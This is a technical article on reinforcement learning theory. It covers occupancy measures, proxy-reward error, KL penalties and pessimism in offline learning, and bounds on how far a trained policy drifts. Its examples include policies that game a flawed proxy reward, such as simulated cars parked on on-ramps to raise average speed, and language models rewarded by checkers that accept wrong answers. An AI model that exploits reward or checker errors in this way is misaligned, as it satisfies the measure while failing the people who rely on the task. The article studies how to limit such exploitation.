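# Pessimism and KL penalties as limits on occupancy drift in reinforcement learning

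## Why optimising an estimated reward changes which states a policy visits

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the total. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they optimise an approximation, such as a hand-made formula or a model fitted to people's judgements. The approximation tends to be accurate for the kind of behaviour its designers had in mind, but training changes the system's behaviour and can lead it into situations where nobody has checked the approximation. Pessimism and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty are two constraints meant to limit this drift.

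### The occupancy measure

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step t, the process is in a state s_t, and the system takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps.

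The return of a policy is the discounted total reward it collects on average. With a factor 1 − γ in front, the return sits on the same scale as a single reward:

J(π, r) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

Many papers leave this factor out, and their returns are then H times larger, which matters when comparing bounds.

The occupancy measure d^π is the discounted share of steps that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

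d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The shares sum to 1, so d^π is a probability distribution. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) uses an equivalent description, in which the run stops with probability 1 − γ after every action, and d^π(s, a) is the probability that it stops right after taking action a in state s.

Grouping the terms of the return by state and action, instead of by time step, gives

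J(π, r) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) · r(s, a)

The return is therefore the average reward under the occupancy measure. It depends on the policy only through d^π and on the designers' choices only through r. As *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out, the return is linear in the occupancy measure but nonlinear in the policy. It is nonlinear in the policy because changing the action in one state changes how often the policy visits later states.

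A small change in a policy's action probabilities can greatly change how often it visits each state. For example, a task might have two states and γ = 0.99, with the policy starting in the first state, where one action leads permanently to the second. If the policy picks that action with probability 0.1% per step, it spends 9% of its discounted time in the second state. Raising the probability by 1.9 percentage points, to 2%, raises that share to 66%.

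*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that a modest change in a policy's action probabilities can greatly change the states it visits. The paper uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy decides how much insulin to give. One policy was only somewhat more likely than the starting policy to give slightly less insulin, but the glucose levels it typically produced were far outside the healthy range.

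### Proxy reward, true reward and the gain identity

Call the reward that the designers care about the true reward, r, and the one that training optimises the proxy reward, r̂. The reward error is the difference at each state and action:

e(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)

When e is positive, the proxy overestimates how good the action is. Training starts from a trusted reference policy, π_ref, whose occupancy measure is d^ref.

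Because the return is an average, the proxy return of any policy equals its true return plus its average error, and that average runs over the policy's own occupancy measure. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this fact in the one-step case. Writing it down once for the optimised policy and once for the reference policy, and subtracting, gives the gain identity:

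J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) = [ J(π, r̂) − J(π_ref, r̂) ] − Σ_{s,a} [ d^π(s, a) − d^ref(s, a) ] · e(s, a)

The true gain over the reference policy exactly equals the proxy gain minus the change in average error between the two occupancy measures. A developer can estimate the proxy gain during training by running both policies and scoring them, but can't estimate the change in average error this way because the error is unknown.

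An error in r̂ that is the same everywhere does no harm, because it cancels when the two policies' returns are compared. An error at a state and action that both policies visit equally often also cancels. Harm comes from errors in places that the new policy visits more than the old one. Training can push the policy towards places where r̂ is too high, because the objective doesn't distinguish them from places where r is high, and moving to either raises the proxy return.

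A proxy reward can have a small average error under the reference policy and still fail when a policy is optimised against it. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the proxy is exactly right except on a small set of states and actions, where it gives 1 and the true reward is 0. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time there, the proxy's average error under that policy is 0.001. If the optimised policy spends half its time there, the average error rises by 0.499 to 0.5. Suppose also that the optimised policy's proxy return is 0.3 higher than the reference policy's. Its true return then changes by 0.3 − 0.499, or about −0.2, so the policy is worse than the one it started from even though the training curve shows a solid rise in proxy return.

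Laidlaw and colleagues report a less artificial case from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of many human-driven ones. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained on average speed alone learned to park autonomous cars on the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but trapped the cars behind them. Its median true reward over five training runs was −57.4 thousand in the simulator's units, against −2.3 thousand for the reference policy. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so checking the proxy against ordinary traffic would not have revealed the fault.

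The same thing can happen with a learned proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of a language model's responses and then train the language model to score well on it. They usually check the reward model by measuring its error on responses like those it was trained on. Tang and colleagues treat this error only as a baseline that can worsen as the policy moves away from the training distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes over-optimisation as the result of training a reward model on the starting policy's outputs and then applying it to a policy that keeps moving further from that starting point. It proposes refitting the reward model periodically, giving more weight to examples that the current policy would be likely to produce. *How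 Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that a reward model should be judged by the true reward of the policy it leads to, and that low prediction error on the reference policy's outputs is not enough.

In the common form of RLHF, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so only its responses drift. This no longer holds when a language model works over many turns or uses tools, because its earlier outputs affect its later inputs.

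### Errors that more data remove, and errors that they do not

The gain identity holds whatever caused the error, but the cause decides what kind of guarantee is possible.

Sampling error comes from having too few observations and shrinks as data accumulate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate it with a bandit, a decision problem with one state and one step. The learner averages the past rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average. Each average is unbiased, but picking the highest favours overestimates. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the data contain 400 trials of it, while another is worth 0 and the data contain a single trial, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The worthless action has the higher average about 31% of the time. With twenty such worthless actions, at least one almost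 certainly has a higher average than the better action. The learner then chooses an action *because* its estimate is wrong, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation.

Misspecification is error that more data cannot remove. A reward based on average speed leaves out the people stuck on the ramp, and recording more traffic would not change that. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

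A learner can gauge sampling error by computing a confidence interval for each estimate from the data, and theorems can guarantee that the loss goes to zero as the dataset grows. These methods do not work for misspecification, because the data are labelled with the proxy reward, and an interval computed from them converges to the proxy. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how wrong the proxy is, and usually also a limit on how far the policy moves. Laidlaw and colleagues make this distinction about their own work, which resembles research on limited data but, they say, starts from a fundamentally different difficulty.

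Real reward models have both kinds of error. The two are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because data remove sampling error only for the kinds of responses they cover. If the reference policy never produces some kind of response, a larger dataset from that policy leaves the proxy's value for such responses as uncertain as before.

### Offline learning, coverage and the two constraints

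**Offline learning** means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying anything out. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate it with clinical trials and online education, where experimenting on patients or students can do harm and nobody has an accurate simulator of them. The simplest approach is the plug-in estimator, which fits a model to the data and returns the policy that is optimal for that model, ignoring uncertainty. The standard measure of success is regret, the true return of a comparison policy (often, but not necessarily, the best possible one) minus that of the learned policy. RLHF is partly offline, because the human judgements behind the reward model are usually a fixed dataset, but the language model can generate unlimited new responses during training.

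**Coverage** describes how well the data represent the states and actions a given policy would visit. The most common measure, single-policy concentrability (C*), is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the comparison policy's occupancy to the share of the data there. If the comparison policy spends 20% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, C* is at least 20. Older guarantees needed good coverage of every policy the learner might consider, which is a much stronger requirement than covering one good policy and can be impractical. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree-shaped task, where each sequence of actions leads to its own endpoint. With two actions and twenty steps, there are over a million endpoints, and the worst ratio across policies is at least that large whatever the data distribution.

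**Pessimism** makes that weaker requirement sufficient. The learner replaces each estimate with the lower end of its confidence interval and optimises that. In the bandit above, with a margin of three standard errors, the well-tested action scores about 0.35. An action with a single trial now needs an observed reward above 3.35 to win, and the chance that any of the twenty gets one is below 1%. More generally, a policy that maximises the proxy has regret of at most its average reward error e minus the comparison policy's average error. Pessimism lowers the estimates until, with high probability, e is nowhere positive. The learned policy's error then can't add to the regret, so the regret is at most the amount by which the learner underestimated the comparison policy. This amount is small if the data cover that policy well. Jiang and Xie describe the effect as staying within the current data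 distribution. The argument requires confidence intervals that contain the true values, so pessimism mainly addresses sampling error.

**The KL penalty** leaves the reward estimates alone and charges the policy for departing from the reference. The KL divergence between two distributions over actions is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability. Training then maximises

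J(π, r̂) − β · (average over the states that π visits of the KL divergence from π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets the price, and a small β means a loose constraint. The policy that maximises this quantity is the regularised optimum. In a one-step problem it has a simple form: multiply the reference probability of each action by exp(r̂/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Many recent theorems bound regularised regret, which is the gap measured on return minus penalty. It is a different quantity from regret on the true reward, and a small value of one does not by itself imply a small value of the other.

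The KL penalty does not depend on how much data supports an action, so it penalises a shift towards a well-tested response as much as an equally large shift towards an untested one. It can substitute for caution about the data mainly when the reference policy collected the data, which, as Liu notes, is often the case in language-model fine-tuning.

The usual KL penalty also constrains actions directly and states only indirectly. In the two-state task above, moving from 0.1% to 2% adds a penalty of about 0.04β at each step in the first state, or 0.014β averaged over the states the policy visits. If the proxy wrongly gives a reward of 1 in the second state and 0 in the first, the move raises the proxy return by 0.57, and β would have to exceed about 40 for the penalty to outweigh that gain. Laidlaw and colleagues saw something similar in the insulin simulator. Their best-tuned KL penalty on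 actions prevented the collapse that occurred without any penalty, but it did not improve on the reference policy, with a median true reward of −73.4 against −72.6 (again in thousands). Penalising the KL divergence between occupancy measures instead raised the median to −48.9.

Pessimism and the KL penalty leave the gain identity unchanged, but they affect which policy training produces, and so how large the identity's unknown last term can become. Inequalities based on a distance between the two occupancy measures give a numerical bound on this term. Someone setting β or the width of a confidence interval therefore has to decide how far the policy may move before the estimated reward can no longer be trusted, and what in the training procedure will enforce that limit.

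## Measuring the drift and what it can cost

Call the last term of the gain identity, the change in average error, the extra error:

X = Σ_{s,a} [ d^π(s, a) − d^ref(s, a) ] · e(s, a)

Computing X exactly requires the true reward, but bounding it from above requires only a distance between the two occupancy measures and some measure of how large or how variable the error is. Such bounds are called change-of-measure inequalities, and the ones below differ mainly in their assumptions about the error.

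One example illustrates all of them. The proxy overrates a flawed region by 10 and is exactly right everywhere else. The reference policy spends 1% of its time in that region, and the new policy 50%. The average error rises from 0.1 to 5, so X is 4.9.

### Turning a distance into a bound

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of |d^π − d^ref| over all state-action pairs. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of pairs. Suppose the error lies somewhere in a range of width B. Since a constant error cancels, we can centre the range on zero. Then |e| is at most B/2, and

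X ≤ (B/2) · Σ |d^π − d^ref| = B · TV

Training logs usually report a KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), converts it:

X ≤ B · √(KL/2)

Here KL is the divergence of d^π from d^ref, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

A different assumption replaces the range with a condition on the tails. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if, for every number λ, the reference average of exp(λ(e − ē)) is at most exp(λ²s²/2), where ē is the average error under the reference policy. Roughly, large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The proof starts from a fact that holds for any function f and follows from the concavity of the logarithm: the new policy's average of f is at most KL plus the logarithm of the reference average of exp(f). Taking f = λ(e − ē) gives λX ≤ KL + λ²s²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing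 λ = √(2KL)/s gives

X ≤ s · √(2KL)

Many papers write this as σ√(2KL). An error with range B satisfies the condition with s = B/2, which gives the Pinsker form again. Applying the result to an error that is 1 on some set and 0 elsewhere proves Pinsker's inequality.

The χ² divergence needs no assumption about tails. Let w = d^π/d^ref be the density ratio, so that χ² is the variance of w under the reference distribution, and let σ be the ordinary standard deviation of the error there. Since w averages 1 under the reference, X equals the reference average of (w − 1)(e − ē). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

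X ≤ σ · √χ²

Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that this bound is tight. Equality holds when the proxy overrates each option in proportion to w − 1, so no tighter bound is possible from σ and χ² alone. They study a robot planner that samples 256 candidate plans and scores them with a learned reward. If the planner always executes the top-scoring plan, √χ² is √255, or about 16, and the extra error can reach about 16 standard deviations. They use the bound to derive a rule for when to stop searching harder.

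The last bound uses the maximum density ratio C, the largest value of w. Subtracting the smallest error, e_min, makes the error non-negative everywhere without changing X, so

X ≤ (C − 1) · (ē − e_min)

This bound requires only the average error under the reference policy, but a single state-action pair with a very large ratio d^π/d^ref can make it too loose to be useful. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* weakens the condition on the ratio to d^π(A) ≤ C · d^ref(A) + τ for every set A.

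The ratio may then exceed C in places, as long as the excess probability there totals at most τ. The 2026 paper proves that this condition is equivalent to a cap on a trimmed version of the maximum ratio. When the condition holds and the error lies between 0 and B, the new policy's average error is at most C · ē + B · τ.

| Distance | Value in the example | What must be known about the error | Bound on X (true value 4.9) |
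|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.49 | range, 10 | 4.9 |
| KL, by Pinsker | 1.61 nats | range, 10 | 9.0 |
| KL, sub-Gaussian | 1.61 nats | parameter s, 3.27 | 5.9 |
| χ² | 24.3 | standard deviation σ, 0.995 | 4.9 |
| Maximum ratio | 50 | average above the minimum, 0.1 | 4.9 |

Three of the bounds are exact here because the error and the density ratio each take only two values, and both are high in the same region. These bounds are looser when the error varies in more complicated ways.

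In the sub-Gaussian row, the parameter s is more than three times the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation in place of s in s√(2KL) would give 1.8, well under half the true extra error. The ratio of s to the standard deviation grows as the flaw gets rarer. If the reference policy visited the flawed region one time in a million, the standard deviation would be 0.01 and the smallest valid s about 1.9. For heavy-tailed errors, no finite s exists and, as Bakshi and Bose note, the √KL bound fails.

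### Rare behaviour under a KL limit

Pinsker's inequality is loose in the example because it ignores how rare the flawed region was to begin with. It would let a KL of 1.61 nats raise the region's share from 1% to 91%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a 2025 textbook,

 makes the same comparison for confidence intervals: the textbook shows that the exact two-outcome KL inequality is never looser than the version relaxed by Pinsker, and that it is much tighter when the observed frequency is small.

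The exact version comes from the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Take any set A with probability q under the reference and p under the new policy, and merge everything into "in A" and "not in A":

KL ≥ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is at least p · log(1/q) minus the entropy of a two-way choice, and that entropy never exceeds log 2. Rearranging gives a bound on rare events:

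p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/q)

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses the same steps to show how often a bandit algorithm must incur a large loss. The next table applies the bound to behaviours of different rarity, with the KL and χ² divergences fixed at their values in the example.

| Probability under the reference | Pinsker's limit | Rare-event bound | Exact maximum at this KL | Exact maximum at this χ² |
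|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 0.49% |
| 1 in a billion | 90% | 11.1% | 9.3% | 0.016% |

A KL limit therefore gives little protection against behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. Reducing the behaviour's probability under the reference policy, q, from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the highest probability it can reach only from 14.7% to 9.3%. The 1/log(1/q) rate is tight, since *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) constructs policies that reach it by shifting probability onto one rare action. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) finds the same rate for KL and shows that the other divergences it studies, which include χ², allow far less amplification. Under χ², the maximum shrinks roughly in proportion to the square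 root of q.

For small targets, the log 2 term dominates the rare-event bound, so it's better to solve the two-outcome inequality directly. For instance, guaranteeing that one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 1% requires a KL below about 0.08 nats.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study language models rewarded by automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. They use Pinsker's inequality to limit the change in how often a model produces wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the reference policy produces them 2% of the time and the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.02 nats, the new policy produces them at most 12% of the time. The inequality limits the size of the change but not its direction, so behaviour that is already common may remain common even when the KL is small. The final frequency is guaranteed to be small only if the reference's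 frequency and the KL are both small.

### From single steps to the occupancy measure

The distances so far compare occupancy measures. Applying these bounds to the usual KL penalty, which compares action probabilities, requires a limit on how much small differences at each step can add up to.

For total variation, let α be the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. A policy's state occupancy is a mixture of the starting distribution, with weight 1 − γ, and the distribution one step after the current occupancy, with weight γ. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) subtracts this equation for one policy from the same equation for the other. The starting distributions cancel and two terms remain. One is the existing difference carried forward a step, which cannot grow, because passing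 two distributions through the same transition rule never moves them further apart. The other comes from choosing different actions and is at most α. So

TV(states) ≤ γ · TV(states) + γ · α, and hence TV(states) ≤ α · γ/(1 − γ)

Including the action chosen in each state adds another α, so the factor becomes 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon H. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives both this factor and the one for states alone. Papers that use the plain sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, give the states-only factor as 2γ/(1 − γ).

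*FR-LUX* (2025), a paper on portfolio management, has a more intuitive proof. It runs the two policies side by side and has them make the same choice whenever possible. If they diverge with probability at most α at each step, they have diverged by step t with probability at most tα, and the discounted average of t is γ/(1 − γ).

In the two-state task described earlier, with γ = 0.99, the action probabilities differ by 0.019 in the first state and the state occupancies differ by 0.57, about 30 times as much. Many published versions of the bound, including the one in *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), use the largest difference in any state. Here that gives a bound of 99 × 0.019 = 1.88, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. Using the average difference over the states the new policy visits gives 0.63, close to the actual 0.57.

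KL adds up more simply. The probability of a whole path is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The KL between paths is therefore the sum of the expected KLs at each step. If each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every action, this sum equals H times K, where K is the KL per step averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state and action of such a run, so by the data-processing inequality

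KL(d^π, d^ref) ≤ H · K

In the two-state task, K is 0.014 nats, which looks negligible on a training log. But the occupancy KL is 1.0 nats, within its bound of 1.4 nats.

Adding up KL along the path and then applying Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(H · K/2), or 0.83 in this task, whereas applying Pinsker at each step and then multiplying by the horizon gives H · √(K/2), or 8.3. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, the error from training a language model on responses from a slightly different version of itself. The classical bound on that error grows with the square of the response length T. The paper derives one bound that grows as T^(3/2), the rate that results from adding up KL before converting to total variation, and another that grows as T. Both depend on the largest divergence at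 any token (a word or piece of a word). *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives a version based on the average divergence along a response, which is tighter for long responses.

Even with the better accounting, long responses use up a KL budget quickly. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At 10 nats, the rare-event bound doesn't limit how often the trained policy produces any type of response that the reference produces more than about once in 44,000 responses. The χ² divergence grows faster because it compounds. If every step independently contributes a χ² of 0.01, the value for a 1,000-step path is about 21,000. The χ² of the occupancy measure can be much smaller, so a path-level figure can greatly overstate the drift.

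Worst-case bounds that contain several factors of the horizon are rarely useful as numbers. Xie and colleagues, who train teams of language models one member at a time, subtract a penalty for occupancy drift from the guaranteed gain of each update. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, but the penalty is below 100 only if the KL in every state is below about a billionth of a nat. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that two well-known guarantees of this type become vacuous as γ approaches 1, even after rescaling the return.

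The horizon matters less when the starting state soon stops affecting the system's behaviour. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that, if the process settles into its long-run behaviour within a mixing time τ from any starting point, occupancy drift is at most (τ + 2) times the largest change in action probabilities. The two-state task is a bad case because the system can never leave its second state. How well a per-step penalty limits drift therefore depends on how easily the system can recover from a bad action, as well as on how long it runs.

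A large action KL does not imply a large drift in states. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* gives cases in which two policies choose clearly different actions but visit the same states equally often, because the actions do not affect what happens next.

### What a developer can estimate

Action KL is easy to estimate by sampling actions from the new policy, computing each action's log-probability under both policies, and averaging the differences. For a language model, adding these differences over the tokens of a response gives an estimate for the whole response. In one-step RLHF, only the responses drift, so this estimate covers all of the drift. The same log-probabilities also give the density ratio of any sampled response.

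Over many steps, the log-probabilities still give the ratio for a whole path but not for a state, because many paths can lead to the same state. In a small discrete environment, a developer can count visits under each policy and divide. Larger environments need a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference's. With equal numbers of examples from each, the ideal classifier's log-odds equal log(d^π/d^ref), so exponentiating the trained classifier's log-odds estimates the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues train such a network alongside the policy.

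Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original version of this method updated the discriminator too few times per round, so it underestimated the drift. The resulting policies still visited some state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. Training the discriminator for longer substantially reduced those visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy, and the paper does not establish whether the network was undertrained or unable to detect rare events.

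Liu and colleagues also prove that the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the number of samples n at a rate of n^(−1/4), up to an approximation term, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many samples. The error is averaged over the reference distribution, which gives little weight to the places where the ratio is largest. Suppose the reference visits a region one time in a million and the new policy visits it 0.5% of the time. If the estimate misses this region, the average error in the ratio grows by only about 0.005, but the estimated χ² divergence loses about 25, more than the whole χ² of the 1%-to-50% example.

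The error's spread, σ, is no easier to measure. A developer can have people check the proxy on samples from the reference policy, but in the 1%-to-50% example, 100 independent samples have a 37% chance of including none from the flawed region. In that case, σ would appear to be zero. Disagreement among several reward models is an easier substitute, but Bakshi and Bose found that it underestimated the true spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes.

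## Adding pessimism to offline learning

The bounds on extra error depend on how large the reward error can be, which a developer can rarely measure where it matters. Pessimism instead subtracts a margin based on how many times each action was recorded in each state, a count available in every dataset. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls pessimism the "generic recipe" for making decisions from a fixed dataset.

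### A bandit with one well-tested arm

Suppose a dataset covers 101 actions, or arms, with rewards of 0 or 1. One arm has 1,000 trials, and its true mean and observed average are both 0.6. The other 100 arms have one trial each and a true mean of 0.5. About fifty of them give a reward of 1 on that trial, so their observed average is 1. The plug-in learner picks one of these arms and earns 0.5 per trial on average instead of 0.6.

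Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N rewards between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. For all A = 101 intervals to hold at once with probability 95% (δ = 0.05), the margin for arm a is

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

This comes to 0.064 for the well-tested arm and 2.04 for each of the others. The well-tested arm's lower bound is then 0.536, and the others' are at most −1.04, so the pessimistic learner picks the well-tested arm. Another arm would need at least 20 trials to overtake it, even if all of them succeeded.

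The formula comes from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). The paper shows that the plug-in learner can fail even when the data cover the best arm very well. In the example, the best arm supplies 91% of the data, so C* is only 1.1. It proves that, for every dataset size of 500 or more, some bandit with C* of at most 1.1 gives the plug-in learner an expected regret of nearly 0.3. With the margin subtracted, regret shrinks at a rate of √(C*/n) for n samples, apart from logarithmic factors.

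As long as the intervals hold, regret is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the comparison arm, which is at most twice that arm's margin. Regret is therefore at most 0.13 when the comparison is the well-tested arm. The limit rises to 4.08 for an arm with one trial, which is uninformative because rewards never exceed 1. If one of the arms with one trial had a mean of 0.9, the learner would still pick the well-tested arm and lose 0.3 per trial.

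The learner's behavior therefore depends on the width of the margin. With a margin of zero, it is the plug-in learner. As the margin grows, it eventually chooses the arm that appears most often in the data, which amounts to imitation. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their margin is optimal for every dataset. If more than half the data come from the best arm, imitation's expected regret falls exponentially with n. If less than half do, imitation can fail completely, while the pessimistic learner keeps its √(C*/n) rate.

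Pessimism makes the learner avoid states and actions with few records, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the one that collected the data. The margin depends on an arm's number of trials, not on its share of the dataset. If the same 1,000 trials were 0.1% of a million, the margin would still be 0.064, and the learner could go from choosing that arm 0.1% of the time to always choosing it, for a maximum density ratio of 1,000. Jin and colleagues stress that their guarantee doesn't require the learned policy to resemble the one that collected the data.

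### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend this idea to tasks with several steps. In their setting, H is the exact number of steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The central operation is the Bellman backup, which gives the value of an action as its expected immediate reward plus the average value of the state that follows. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it does the following:

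1. It estimates the backup for every state and action from the recorded rewards and next states, using the state values already computed for step h + 1.
2. It subtracts an uncertainty bound Γ_h(s, a). The bounds must be wide enough that, with high probability, no estimated backup at any step is wrong by more than its bound.
3. It clips the result, Q̂_h(s, a), to the possible range, from 0 to the number of steps remaining.
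4. It selects the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state and uses that number as the state's value, V̂_h, when it moves to the step before.

In a small task, Γ_h is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of records of that action in that state at that step. Larger tasks need a model that generalises. For a task that is linear in a vector of features φ(s, a), Jin and colleagues use

Γ_h(s, a) = b · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

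where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded data for that step, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and b is a scaling constant. The bound is small when the data contain many examples with similar features. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, it reduces to the 1/√N form.

Penalties at later steps also lower the values of earlier actions. Suppose the first step offers two actions with 1,000 records each and no immediate reward. The first action leads to a state where a single action has 1,000 records and an average reward of 0.60. The second leads to a state where 1,000 different actions have one record each. Ordinary value iteration values the second state at 1, because some of its actions happened to earn a reward of 1 in their only record. Pessimistic value iteration values the first state at about 0.53 and the second at 0, so it chooses the first action. A penalty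 based only on how often the data contain each first-step action would be the same for both.

### The three parts of the regret

Let u_h(s, a) be the amount by which Q̂_h overestimates the true backup of V̂_{h+1}. (Jin and colleagues use the opposite sign.) For a learned policy π̂ and a comparison policy π*,

regret = Σ_h E_π̂[ u_h ] − Σ_h E_π*[ u_h ] + Σ_h E_π*[ Q̂_h(s_h, π*) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂) ]

Here Q̂_h(s, π) is the average estimate over the actions that π would choose in state s. The equation comes from adding and subtracting the learner's prediction, V̂_1. This prediction exceeds the learned policy's true value by the overestimates along that policy's path, which gives the first term. Comparing the prediction with the comparison policy's true value gives the other two terms. One consists of the overestimates along the comparison policy's path, and the other appears because V̂ is based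 on the learner's choice of actions.

Jin and colleagues call the three terms spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error. In the bandit, the plug-in learner estimates its lucky arm at 1 when the true mean is 0.5, so the first term is 0.5. It estimates the well-tested arm correctly, so the second is 0. The third is 0.60 − 1 = −0.4, and the three terms add up to the regret, 0.1. The first term is the hardest to control because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. The comparison policy doesn't depend on the data, so the learner doesn't select for errors along that policy's path.

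Subtracting Γ_h removes the first term as a source of regret. The estimated backup was wrong by at most Γ_h in either direction, so after the subtraction u_h lies between −2Γ_h and 0. Clipping doesn't change this, because the true backup lies within the same range. The first term is then at most zero. The third is also at most zero, because the learner picks the action with the highest Q̂_h. What remains is at most

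regret ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

The average is over the comparison policy's path in the real environment. It does not involve the learned policy's occupancy measure, which every bound on the extra error depended on, so covering one good policy is enough. The learner can therefore also do much better than the policy that collected the data, since many records of bad actions do no harm.

No algorithm can avoid the remaining term entirely. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a linear task and dataset for which the expected ratio of regret to the uncertainty sum is at least a fixed constant. This lower bound omits the scaling constant b, so it is smaller than their algorithm's upper bound by a factor of roughly b, which grows with the number of features and steps.

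The argument holds only if Γ_h is wide enough everywhere, including places with almost no data. Counts and linear models have formulas for a wide enough Γ_h, but neural networks don't, and disagreement among several networks can understate the error. Where Γ_h is too narrow, u_h can be positive, and the learner will again tend to choose overestimated actions.

### How much data the guarantee needs

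Single-policy concentrability gives a rate for the uncertainty sum. If the comparison policy spends a share d*(s, a) of its time on a state-action pair, the data contain at least about n · d*(s, a)/C* records of that pair. The pair's uncertainty is therefore at most proportional to √(C*/(n · d*)). Averaging this over the comparison policy's occupancy gives √(C*/n) times the sum of √d*. A deterministic policy uses one action in each of the S states, so the sum has at most S nonzero terms and is at most √S. The resulting bound is proportional to √(SC*/n) times some power of the horizon.

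That power depends on how carefully the algorithm sets its penalties. For discounted tasks with effective horizon H, Rashidinejad and colleagues reached √(H⁵SC*/n), using a fresh part of the data for each round of value iteration and a margin of the Hoeffding type. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reuse all the data in every round. They also make the margin depend on how much the value of the next state varies, so actions with predictable consequences get smaller penalties. Apart from logarithmic factors, their regret is at most of order

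√( H³ · S · C* / n )

Rashidinejad and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order √(H³S(C* − 1)/n), so no method can improve the rate much unless C* is close to 1. Li, Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, with a slightly smaller measure of coverage in place of C*.

On the scale of a single reward, the rate becomes √(H·S·C*/n). With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and C* = 10, a regret of 0.02 on that scale would require 250 million recorded transitions if the constant in front were 1. The explicit constants that Li, Shi and colleagues give, which they call conservative, multiply this number by about three million and a logarithmic factor. The formula is more useful for comparing datasets than for choosing a dataset size. Doubling C* doubles the number of transitions needed for the same regret.

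### Penalising each estimate or the whole value function

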